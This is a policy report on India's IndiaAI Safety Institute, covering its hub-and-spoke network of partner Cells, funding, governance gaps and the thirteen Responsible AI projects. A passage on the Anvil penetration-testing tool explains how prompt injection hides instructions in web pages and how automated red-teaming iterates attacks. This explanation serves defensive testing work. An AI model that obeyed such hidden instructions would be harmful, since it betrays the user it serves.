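# The IndiaAI Safety Institute and Its Hub-and-Spoke Design

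## Why India chose a coordinating institute

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a public body for research into the risks of artificial intelligence, on 30 January 2025. MeitY chose a hub-and-spoke model over a single large laboratory for testing AI systems. A central body (the hub) sets and assigns the work, and partner organisations such as universities and companies (the spokes) carry it out. Accounts differ on whether the institute exists yet. In September 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, described it as a working network. A year later, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) was still calling for one.

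Governments began to set up AI safety institutes after the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then, companies had only briefed officials on the risks of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). At Bletchley the companies agreed to independent testing, and governments needed somebody to do it. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body, usually publicly funded, that evaluates AI models, works on methods for measuring their risks and gives ministers technical advice. The British institute had tested five models by June 2024. Most of these institutes cannot give companies orders, with the main exception being the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers under the EU's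 AI Act.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its safety pillar

The Indian institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme that the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of 10,371.92 crore rupees (a crore is ten million, so about 104 billion rupees). PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes the Mission's purpose as speeding up AI innovation through public-private partnerships. A division of the Digital India Corporation, which is under MeitY, runs the Mission through seven pillars. The sums below come from MeitY's December 2024 answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament. The descriptions come from a second answer given the same day, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

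| Pillar | What it pays for | Allocation (crore rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10,000 or more graphics processors for shared use | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian large multimodal models | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI startups at every stage | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships, courses and data labs in smaller cities | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI tools for health care, farming, governance and similar uses | 689.05 |
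| Datasets Platform | Access to public-sector data | 199.55 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety tools, self-assessment checklists, governance frameworks | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 |

Safe and Trusted AI, the pillar that houses the institute, gets 20.46 crore rupees over five years, or about 2.4 million US dollars at the exchange rate of late 2024. That is about 0.2 per cent of the Mission's budget and a fifth of what it sets aside for overheads. MeitY published these allocations before it announced the institute, so the figure is the budget for the pillar, not for the institute itself.

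### From Seoul to the announcement

The idea of an AI safety institute came to India through diplomacy. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including India, and an EU representative adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes in international cooperation and planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets through them. The wording was "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", so India could sign without promising to create anything. The day before, ten countries and the EU, but not India, had gone further by endorsing the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which governments then used as the basis for an international network of institutes.

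Mohanty and Bharadwaj saw India's part in the ministerial statement as a sign of political interest, and in June 2024 they argued for a national institute. The Mission already had a safety pillar and Indian tools were in development, but no institution supported this work. Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected companies to like the idea, since a government that could do its own testing might see less need for burdensome regulation. They asked only that the government bring the interested parties together to discuss it.

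*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) describes how opinion in industry, government and civil society had split by September. One camp wanted an institute so that the countries of the Global North would not write the world's safety norms alone. The other asked whether it would become one more bureaucracy, and whether India was considering it only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri, also of Carnegie India, proposed a compromise in which a physical site, perhaps in a leading technology university, would be connected to groups already working on AI, and all rule-making would be left to the ministries. It would not need to be called an "institute". MeitY announced a design close to this one four months later, though the resemblance does not prove influence.

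MeitY held its own consultation on 7 October 2024. Additional secretary Abhishek Singh chaired the meeting, according to Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, which relayed a Hindustan Times report. The ministry had already sent two sets of questions to a group that included Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, industry associations, several of the Indian Institutes of Technology (the country's best-known engineering universities) and a few civil society groups. The headings of one reply, the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), suggest that the ministry was still seeking views on the organisational structure that would best let the institute grow, as well as on its core objectives, its partners at home and abroad, and ways of developing safety tools for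 Indian conditions.

On 20 December Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked the government whether it saw the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator" and whether it had settled a procedure for choosing the institute's members. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, gave one written answer to all parts of the question. Most of it covers India's place in a Stanford ranking, its share of projects on the software platform GitHub, and progress under each pillar. Only the last paragraph deals with the institute, and there Prasada wrote that the consultation had covered its "framework, scope, and operational model". He did not say whether the institute would only advise, and he did not mention the selection of members.

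Six weeks later Vaishnaw announced the institute at a press event that was mostly about computing power. The official account, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), has many pages on processors, their hourly prices and a plan to host the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers, but only about a paragraph on the institute. Under the design outlined there, the institute would work with academia, startups, industry and ministries, and do research on Indian datasets that took account of the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity". The Mission would incubate it. Research institutions and private partners would join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which had already selected eight projects and opened a second call.

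The announcement did not specify the institute's staff size, budget, director or legal form. The missing legal form matters because, by the same account, the Mission has a four-year sunset clause (the Rajya Sabha was told five years), and an institute with no legal existence outside the Mission could lapse with it. The word "incubated" may imply later independence, but MeitY gave no date or route for it. MeitY left the working arrangements to later documents, starting with a call for partners in May 2025.

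### The case for a hub and spokes

MeitY named the hub-and-spoke model in January 2025 without arguing for it. The nearest thing to an official defence came in a speech by the minister, Vaishnaw, on 15 September 2025, which PTI covered in Daily Excelsior's *India adopts techno legal approach for AI safety*. He said the institute "is a virtual institute, which basically is a network of institutes", and that each node had taken one problem to solve. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* adds his example of IIT Jodhpur, which was working on detecting deepfakes.

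Vaishnaw tied this division of labour to what the government calls a techno-legal approach. He said India would have engineers build the safeguards and let the right regulatory structure evolve afterwards, while many other countries pass a law and believe that safety will follow. Chaudhuri traces the approach to India's digital public infrastructure, where developers wrote privacy protections into the software. If safety is mainly a set of engineering problems, it makes sense to give each one to the university team that knows it best, and the centre can stay small.

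The government publicly gave two reasons for choosing a coordinating institute: the division of labour and the wish for research that fits Indian data and society. The other arguments for it come from outside commentators.

Sahiba (2024), of the Delhi think tank The Dialogue, argued for a hub-and-spoke institute by name in *India's AI Safety Institute*, three months before the announcement. She wanted the structure to ensure representation. The hub would drive the agenda, while the spokes had to include startups, large companies, universities, civil society organisations and government bodies. The law firm Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports more practical arguments from a roundtable of over 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. Several participants thought that regional partners could respond better to local problems, and that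 farming and health care needed specialists whom a central office would not have. They also hoped the structure would consolidate work that different ministries were duplicating. Some participants instead discussed a consortium of equals, and others a more decentralised arrangement.

Participants in the roundtable listed shortages of data, computing infrastructure and skilled people, and asked for solutions that work with few resources, but they did not claim that a hub-and-spoke design would be cheaper. It very probably is, at least for the ministry, because partner universities already employ the researchers and own the laboratories. A pillar with 20.46 crore rupees for five years could hardly have paid for a large testing centre of its own. Sahiba wanted the institute "well-funded and staffed with cutting-edge researchers", which would be hard to achieve on that budget.

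One can also argue that the hub-and-spoke design let India move quickly, though neither Sahiba nor the roundtable promised speed. By December 2024 MeitY had already picked its first eight projects, at places such as IIT Jodhpur, IIT Roorkee and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur. Because these spokes were in place before the hub, the ministry could announce an institute without waiting for a building. The complaint in the Hindustan Times twenty months later raises doubts about whether the ministry could coordinate the institute as quickly.

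Language is probably the best argument for the hub-and-spoke design. The ministers in Seoul had recognised that testing methods must take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Tamil or Marathi. Teams in many states are better placed to notice this than a single central team. But the design doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work. According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, was still pointing in October 2026 to a lack of indigenous benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items researchers use to compare AI systems.

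The official plan differs from outside proposals on the role of civil society. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a non-profit that works with marginalised communities, had asked for at least 20 per cent of the institute's representation to go to civil society organisations. In the January announcement, MeitY listed academia, startups, industry and government as the institute's partners. It did not name civil society, though the phrase "all relevant stakeholders" leaves room for it.

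### Adviser or regulator

People had been discussing O'Brien's question since the summer. Most supporters of an Indian institute wanted it to advise. Participants at the Ikigai Law roundtable agreed that it should have no regulatory powers and should instead support existing regulators with research, voluntary standards and guidance on testing. One reason is that companies have less to fear from an adviser than from an inspector, so a body with a clearly separate role can have frank conversations with them. Another reason is political. The industry sceptics whom Chaudhuri met objected most to another office with rules to enforce, and an institute without powers removes that objection. This fits with Vaishnaw's speech of September 2025, in which the minister said that the government tilts towards innovation when it conflicts with regulation.

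The main objection, made most fully by Sridhar (2024) in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, is that companies can ignore advice. Sridhar, who teaches law in Chennai, understood the October 2024 plan to be for an institute with no enforcement power, whose frameworks companies could adopt or ignore. Sridhar argued that this amounts to self-regulation, since each company decides whether the standards suit it, and the decision escapes democratic scrutiny. As evidence, Sridhar cited data protection, where India also preferred light regulation and the average cost of a data breach has kept rising. That evidence is rather weak, because breaches can become more expensive for many reasons. Sridhar's argument about institutions is stronger. Britain's institute has no powers either, but the British government asked its existing regulators to apply a set of AI principles. Sridhar wrote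 that India had no regulator working on AI enforcement and that Parliament had weakened the proposed Data Protection Board compared with earlier drafts, so an advisory institute would be "the only guiding body for a while".

Supporters of the advisory model partly answer this by saying that enforcement belongs elsewhere. Chaudhuri would leave it to the ministries in charge of each sector, and the roundtable to existing law such as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. Sridhar accepts part of this argument, agreeing that an institute can usefully supplement agencies that have real power, though the EU's AI Office combines both roles in one body. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone else in India will make binding rules and act on the institute's findings. The Digital Empowerment Foundation suggested something in between. Every AI project would have its own safety committee,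 and nobody could deploy the technology without the committee's clearance. The institute would have no power of its own, but each committee would include one outside expert from a list that the institute keeps.

For almost two years after the announcement, the government favoured voluntary measures, and MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are not binding. The government's tone changed in October 2026. Business Standard reported on 7 October that Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, had called for wider consultation on AI safety rules. A day later, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month on regulating AI, including safety, deepfakes and harm to users.

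## How the hub and its partners are meant to work

The working arrangements missing from MeitY's January announcement began to appear on 9 May 2025, when IndiaAI, the division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, published a call for expressions of interest, a notice inviting organisations to apply as partners. IndiaAI set a deadline of 9 June and later moved it to 9 July. The call also gave the institute a mandate in four parts:

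- to drive research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce the risks of AI
- to write frameworks, guidelines and protocols for governing AI in India
- to lead training and awareness programmes
- to strengthen India's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems"

This mandate includes building benchmarks but not testing particular AI products. Testing is mentioned only among the subjects that partners can work on and, six months later, in the Governance Guidelines. IndiaAI also did not explain what preparing for next-generation systems would involve. It could mean examining frontier models before their release, or just keeping up with the research.

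### Who can become a partner

The call was open to Indian universities, research institutions, government agencies, companies, trusts and startups that had expertise in AI, suitable infrastructure and no legal bar against them. Each could submit only one proposal, though IndiaAI encouraged joint applications that made clear who would do what.

fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, summarised the longer submission guidelines behind the call. One response of at most 20 pages had to cover every area in which the applicant offered help, and sending a second meant disqualification. A large university with separate groups for speech, law and medicine therefore had to agree on a common offer before it applied. Bodies registered as trusts or societies, the legal forms that many Indian charities use, were eligible. So civil society groups could apply, although MeitY had not named them in January.

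Indian citizens or people of Indian origin had to hold at least 51 per cent of an applicant's shares, and subsidiaries of foreign corporations could not apply. These rules exclude the Indian subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft and Meta, all of which MeitY had consulted in 2024. They prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, a foreign frontier developer testing its own model from inside the network. But an Indian company that builds or sells chatbots can still become a partner, and the institute must find another way to get access to foreign models.

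### Cells and how they get their work

Every partner has to set up a Cell, a dedicated unit inside its organisation that does the work the institute assigns. IndiaAI described the Cells as the institute's "decentralised capacity". Because the Cells do the technical work, the hub doesn't need a laboratory.

Kumar's *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* gives the staffing rules. An expert with more than ten years' experience in AI must lead the Cell, which needs at least three technical staff, one of whom must work at MeitY in New Delhi. This posting may be the most useful part of the design for coordination, because it puts somebody from every Cell in the same building. It also staffs the hub cheaply, since twenty partners would give the ministry twenty technical people it did not have to recruit. The summaries of the guidelines do not explain what these people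 would do there, or whether they would answer to the ministry or to their own employer.

Partners can contribute in seven areas: AI safety research, legal and ethical frameworks, data standards, capacity building, product development, testing and evaluation, and metrology (the science of measurement). Kumar's list also includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to learn how it fails.

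The hub decides which Cell does what. According to the call, it considers each partner's expertise and the support the partner offered in its application, "among other things". fundsforNGOs also lists the detailed proposal for each area, the make-up of the Cell and the institute's own work plan. IndiaAI expects a partner's tasks to change as AI changes.

Unlike a team on an ordinary research grant, which proposes its own project, a Cell agrees to take on work it has not chosen. That may be hard to reconcile with how universities operate, because researchers need results they can publish, while a safety institute often needs somebody to repeat the same dull test on each new version of a model. Neither the call nor the summaries of its guidelines include a procedure for a partner that refuses a task, or for two Cells that want the same one. They also do not specify who writes the work plan,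 how often it changes or whether the public can see it. The whole system depends on that plan, so this is probably the largest gap in the design.

### Money and ownership of results

Partners are to take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, so Cells would presumably draw on the pillar's budget of 20.46 crore rupees. That budget also has to pay for the pillar's research projects and all its other work.

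According to Kumar, partners must cover at least half of the cost themselves. If the government spent the pillar's entire budget on Cells and partners matched it, the total would be about 41 crore over five years, or roughly 8 crore a year for the whole network. A public university may manage its share fairly easily if existing salaries and laboratories count towards it, but a small charity or young startup would find it much harder. The cost rule therefore works against the broad eligibility and favours companies with a commercial reason to take part.

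Applicants also had to accept the government's terms for grants-in-aid, which are grants for a stated purpose. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* sets out such terms in full for another scheme, which falls under the same pillar and funds tools that test AI systems under extreme conditions. The terms for Cells are probably similar.

A stress-testing grant is worth at most 1 crore rupees for one year, so the pillar's full five-year budget would pay for about twenty. Overheads can take up to 5 per cent of a project's budget and travel up to 10 per cent. The grant does not cover computers (the same rule applies to Cells), and IndiaAI supplies no computing power. Teams must report on progress at least every six months and keep audited accounts. They cannot pass the work to another institution and need IndiaAI's approval before collaborating with anyone abroad.

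The institution that does the work owns the resulting intellectual property. Government bodies can get a free licence for non-commercial use but must negotiate terms for commercial use. IndiaAI can also take over ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty", which the terms do not define. A company that has put its own money into a testing tool might well hesitate to accept that clause.

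Researchers do not need permission to publish, but they must acknowledge IndiaAI's support, send it a copy of the paper, and secure any patent before publishing. They are not required to publish, so a team that found a serious fault in a partner's product could stay silent without breaking the terms.

### The institute's place in government

The call covers the hub's relationship with its partners, and the Governance Guidelines of November 2025 cover the institute's relationship with the rest of the government. A committee appointed by MeitY and chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the guidelines. The committee called the institute "recently established" and wanted it to be the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

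The committee wrote that the institute "can operate on a hub-and-spoke model", which makes the network optional. It was firmer about the secretariat, which it said "should" support the institute with research, drafting and capacity building. The secretariat would give the hub permanent staff, but the committee did not suggest a size or a budget for it and asked only for "adequate resources". PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February, repeats that request without giving a figure.

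The table groups the functions that the committee suggested, together with the other bodies that have a part in each.

| Area | What the institute would do | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk assessment | Evaluate AI systems, analyse new risks, forecast effects on jobs, privacy and competition | AI Governance Group, Technology and Policy Expert Committee |
| Draft standards | Draft codes, metrics and testing frameworks | Bureau of Indian Standards, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
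| Advice | Brief policymakers, help companies with voluntary measures, explain how existing laws apply to AI | Expert Committee, NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank), Principal Scientific Adviser |
| Training | Run courses on AI safety | The Mission's FutureSkills pillar, for AI skills in general |
| Work abroad | Represent India in the International Network and similar forums | Ministry of External Affairs |

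Regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would keep enforcing the law in their own sectors, with technical guidance from the institute. Ravindran and colleagues also wanted the institute to send updates on industry compliance to the AI Governance Group, the inter-ministry body they proposed for coordinating AI policy. It is not clear how the institute would know whether companies were complying. The committee asked companies to publish transparency reports, but wanted them to share any report containing sensitive information confidentially with the relevant regulator. It did not mention the institute as a recipient.

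MeitY has since created both bodies that the committee proposed. It set up the AI Governance Group on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The committee had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair and regulators for banking, telecoms, competition and data protection among the members. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* instead lists the electronics and IT minister as chair. The other nine members are a junior minister, senior officials and advisers, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. None of the members is from a regulator, the institute or the health ministry. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, a professional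 association for privacy specialists, calls the absence of regulators a notable gap. The group is still responsible for coordinating policy with regulators.

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which advises the group, dates from the same day. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists six members: the ministry's secretary as chair, Ravindran and another professor, and representatives of three industry associations. Ravindran and colleagues had suggested a panel that also included experts in law, public administration and national security. The institute has no seat on the committee either, and the terms of reference do not mention its reports. All three bodies are meant to study new risks and gaps in the law, so somebody will have to decide whose assessment counts when they disagree.

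The more serious problem is the institute's lack of independence. MeitY houses and funds it. The ministry's secretary chairs the expert committee, and its minister chairs the group that would receive the institute's advice. MeitY is also responsible for promoting AI, and under the IndiaAI Mission it funds Indian companies and universities to build large models. If a Cell found one of those models unsafe, it would report this to the ministry that had funded the model. Government safety institutes elsewhere face the same conflict, because they also sit under ministries that want their AI industries to grow. But the design has no safeguard against it, such as a board with outside members or a duty to publish results.

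### An illustration: medical advice in Hindi and Tamil

To see how the hub and its partners would work together, suppose the institute wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives safe medical advice in Hindi and Tamil. No official document describes such a test.

The hub would first have to add the idea to its work plan. The idea fits the mandate, and IndiaAI has shown interest in the subject by including multilingual questions and how well systems serve smaller language communities in its stress-testing call. But there is no rule on who can ask for a test. A health official who had heard of patients following bad advice could write to the institute, but it would not have to reply.

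Next, the hub would assign the work. Expertise is one of the criteria, so it might choose a Cell in Uttar Pradesh for Hindi and one in Tamil Nadu for Tamil. Both would need doctors as well as engineers. The staffing rules require Cells to have technical staff but not doctors, so the partners would have to find the doctors themselves, perhaps by applying jointly with a medical college.

Partners may also have conflicts of interest. One of the Cells might belong to a company that sells a rival chatbot or has built its own product on the one being tested. The call and the summaries of its guidelines do not require partners to declare such interests or stand aside. It would be wise for the hub to impose such a rule when it assigns the work.

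The Cells would then need access to the chatbot. Typing questions into a public chatbot, as anyone can, may be enough for this test. A more thorough study would need the developer's help, for instance to learn which version of the model was answering or to see how it behaves without its safety filters. The institute cannot demand that help. If the developer is foreign and the Cell's terms match those of the stress-testing call, the Cell would also need IndiaAI's permission to collaborate with it.

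The two Cells must also measure the same thing. If the Hindi team judges 4 per cent of answers unsafe and the Tamil team 9 per cent, the chatbot may be worse in Tamil, but the Tamil doctors may also have been stricter, their questions may have been harder, or the developer may have updated the model between the two tests. To find out which explanations are right, the Cells would need matched questions, a common definition of "unsafe", the same version of the model, and a sample of answers that both teams score. Ravindran and colleagues gave the institute the job of drafting metrics and testing frameworks, so the hub has the authority to supply all this. However, no published rule requires the Cells to use a common method or provides for anyone to check their results before they leave the network.

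If the teams do this well and the gap is real, the Cells would report to the hub, and under terms like those for stress testing they could also publish. The partners would own the test questions. A government hospital could use them free for its own checks, but the developer might have to pay to use them to fix its product. That would be an odd result for a safety programme, although the partners could choose to give the questions away.

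Finally, the finding would have to reach someone with the power to act on it. For health, the Guidelines list the Indian Council of Medical Research and the National Health Authority among the sector bodies that issue and enforce rules. The council is mainly a research organisation, and the authority runs the government's health insurance scheme. It is doubtful that either could order changes to a general-purpose chatbot. They could reasonably argue that the chatbot is MeitY's responsibility, because the committee made MeitY the ministry in charge of regulating AI systems overall. The institute could also take the finding to the AI Governance Group, where the health ministry has no seat.

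The law may be the bigger obstacle. Ravindran and colleagues wanted regulators to act where the use of an AI system had broken a law or a company had failed in its legal duties. An unsafe answer in a test has not hurt anyone yet and may not breach any duty. But they also advised regulators to prioritize threats to life, which can include bad medical advice. That would give regulators a reason to step in, but it doesn't require them to read the report, answer it or explain why they did nothing.

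New legislation could settle who has to act. In April, Aryan's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026) reported that the new governance group would press for a single legal framework covering chatbot developers. But the consultation paper Vaishnaw promised in October had not appeared by 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

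## What has been funded and set up so far

By October 2026 the Safe and Trusted AI pillar had thirteen Responsible AI projects in place to do research and build tools. IndiaAI chose them in two rounds. In the first, it invited proposals on ten themes and received over 2,000 responses, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. It picked one project for each of eight themes and none for the other two. The second round drew more than 400 proposals, and IndiaAI announced the five it selected in the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

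Both rounds opened before MeitY announced the institute on 30 January 2025. The government had picked the first eight projects by 17 October 2024, according to a news agency report of that date archived on NDTV's *Safe And Trusted Ai Pillar* page. The second round opened on 10 December 2024. The projects are good evidence of what the Mission wanted to fund, but they can't show that the Cells work, because the project teams had proposed their own research and IndiaAI did not ask for partners to set up Cells until May 2025.

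The projects are easy to confuse with the institute. In September 2025, Vaishnaw described the institute as a working network and gave deepfake research at IIT Jodhpur as his example. He was probably referring to Saakshya, a second-round project that the university leads, which would make his example an ordinary research grant.

### The thirteen projects

The first eight projects in this table come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer to Parliament in December 2024, and the other five from the Press Information Bureau release.

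| Purpose | Project | Who runs it | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detection | Saakshya, for detecting and governing deepfakes | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | 2 |
| | AI Vishleshak, for audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's Directorate of Forensic Services | 2 |
| | Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur | 2 |
| Bias | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets | IIT Roorkee | 1 |
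| | Reducing bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur | 1 |
| | Tools for assessing the fairness of a model | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
| | Gender bias in agricultural language models | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | 2 |
| Privacy and unlearning | Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur | 1 |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
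| Explainability | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | 1 |
| Auditing and testing | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for audits with public participation | Civic Data Labs | 1 |
| | Track-LLM, for transparency and risk assessment of language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | 1 |
| | Anvil, for penetration testing of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | 2 |

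Seven of the thirteen projects deal with bias or deepfakes. Universities take part in eleven. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, is involved in three. Its involvement may help bring research on fairness, privacy and language models into Indian standards.

### How some of the tools would work

The two lists give little beyond titles, but most titles name well-known techniques. Saakshya (Hindi for "evidence") is a "multi-agent" system, meaning that several AI programs share the job. It also uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents and bases its answer on them.

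A system of this kind might send a suspicious video to one agent that checks whether the lips match the words, and to another that analyses the voice. A third agent would search a collection of known fakes, and perhaps the rules on what platforms must remove. A final agent would weigh the findings and write an explanation. An official could check that explanation, whereas many detectors give only a score. The developers could also add a new kind of fake to the collection without retraining the whole system. But a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict.

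A detector's mistakes matter because genuine videos vastly outnumber fakes. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine videos. It would flag 95 fakes and 999 genuine videos, so more than nine in ten of the flagged videos would be genuine. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove AI-generated content that a court or competent authority flags, according to The New Indian Express. If an authority relied on such a detector, there would be little time to correct a mistake.

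Forensic laboratories are obvious users for AI Vishleshak. The Home Ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that its forensic institutions use AI in digital investigations but not yet for forged documents, because the technology needs more validation. The project's title includes two properties that a forensic laboratory would need. Adversarial robustness means that the tool still works when a forger has altered the material to fool it, and domain generalisation means that it works on material unlike its training data. Detectors often generalise poorly because they learn the flaws of particular deepfake generators and miss the output of newer ones.

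Anvil is a tool for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Attacks on a language model are mostly text. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page follows it instead of the user's request. A testing tool typically sends a model many such attacks, uses a second program to judge which succeeded, and then varies the ones that came close. If 30 attacks in 1,000 succeed, the developer has a failure rate of 3 per cent and 30 examples to fix. The rate depends on which attacks are included, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in a mixture of Hindi and English.

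The gender bias study examines language models used in farming. Digital Futures Lab is a research group, and Karya pays people to produce language data. The simplest test for such bias uses pairs of questions that differ only in the farmer's sex. A model is biased if it gives a man a list of loans but gives a woman advice to ask her husband, and testers can count how often this happens over many pairs. In Hindi, a woman does not need to mention her sex, because her verb endings usually reveal it. A benchmark translated from English could easily miss this. According to its title, the project will also produce "digital public goods" for benchmarking, which are free resources that other testers can use.

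IIT Jodhpur's first-round project is about machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data, such as one person's medical record, without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers usually check the result against a model trained without that data. For a large generative model, training this second model is very expensive.

### Results and money

The parliamentary standing committee has already asked for a briefing on the progress of the projects on machine unlearning, synthetic data, health care bias and algorithm auditing. MeitY's reply began with the number of applications and a table of the winners.

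The government's two lists don't include results, project budgets or deadlines. In October 2026 Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, was still describing the programme by the number of projects, at least in Business Standard's account. The university teams may well have published their own papers. But two years have passed since the first eight selections, so it would be reasonable for the Mission to list the finished tools and the organisations that use them.

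The cost of the thirteen projects is also unknown. If each cost 1 crore rupees, the most that IndiaAI offers for a stress-testing tool, they would use almost two-thirds of the pillar's 20.46 crore and leave about 7.5 crore for the Cells and everything else. The standing committee's March 2026 report repeats the original figure for the pillar, more than a year after MeitY added an institute to the pillar's tasks.

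The stress-testing call is a later addition to the pillar. IndiaAI wants tools that show how AI systems behave during natural disasters, cyber-attacks and other disruptions. Each proposal has to cover at least two of four areas:

- unusual or manipulated inputs, including prompt injection and text that mixes languages
- operating problems such as surges in traffic, weak connections or the failure of a model that the system depends on
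- harmful outputs and worse performance for particular groups
- leaks of private data and theft of the model itself

IndiaAI excludes ordinary load testing, which measures only whether a system can handle traffic. A tool that met these conditions would suit the institute because a Cell could run it again on each new version of a system. Shrivastava's total was still thirteen in October 2026, which suggests that no stress-testing project had started by then.

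### Does the institute exist?

Officials have described the institute's status in different ways. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser posted the January 2025 announcement that the institute "will be set up". By May, IndiaAI was inviting organisations to become partners of the institute, which already had a mandate.

LatestLY's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026* covers a statement on AI policy that Vaishnaw gave to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 30 July 2025. A Lokmat Times report of what appears to be the same statement includes the claim that India "has established" the institute. Ravindran and colleagues called it "recently established" in the Governance Guidelines of November 2025. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust".

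Four months later, the official account put the institute at an earlier stage than before. On 29 July 2026 Prasada, the minister of state, gave the Lok Sabha a written reply that covered the institute as well as training laboratories and fellowships. ANI's report on the reply, *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), states that the institute "is being established". According to Business Standard, Shrivastava said on 7 October that the Mission intended to add more projects once the institute was formally constituted.

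These statements may be less contradictory than they look. A ministry can treat an institute as established once it has approved the idea, set a mandate and begun to look for partners. Formal constitution normally requires more, such as an order that creates the body and names its members, like the one MeitY issued for the Technology and Policy Expert Committee in April 2026. Shrivastava's remark deserves the most weight because he helps run the Mission that houses the institute, and because his remark is later and more specific than the others. On that reading, the institute was a policy and a plan for a network in October 2026, but not yet a constituted body.

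By early December 2026, MeitY did not appear to have taken that last step. IndiaAI did not appear to have published a list of partners, although applications had closed seventeen months earlier. The official descriptions of the institute include no director, staff numbers or finished tests. Some Cells may have begun work without publicity, but a university that wanted to join or a company that wanted its model tested would not know whom to approach.

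### Local harms and frontier risks

Judging by their titles, none of the thirteen projects examines what harm someone could do with a frontier model, such as breaking into a bank's computers. Anvil comes closest, but it tests whether an attacker can manipulate a model, not whether the model can help attack something else.

There is a good case for starting with harms that people in India already suffer. The Home Ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that criminals use deepfakes of well-known people to sell fraudulent investments. Its cybercrime centre had sent notices to have 175 web addresses with unlawful deepfakes or other AI-generated content removed or blocked, far fewer than the 1,345 it had acted against for online gambling and betting. But the 175 covers only addresses named in official notices, and the number of fakes and victims must be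 far higher.

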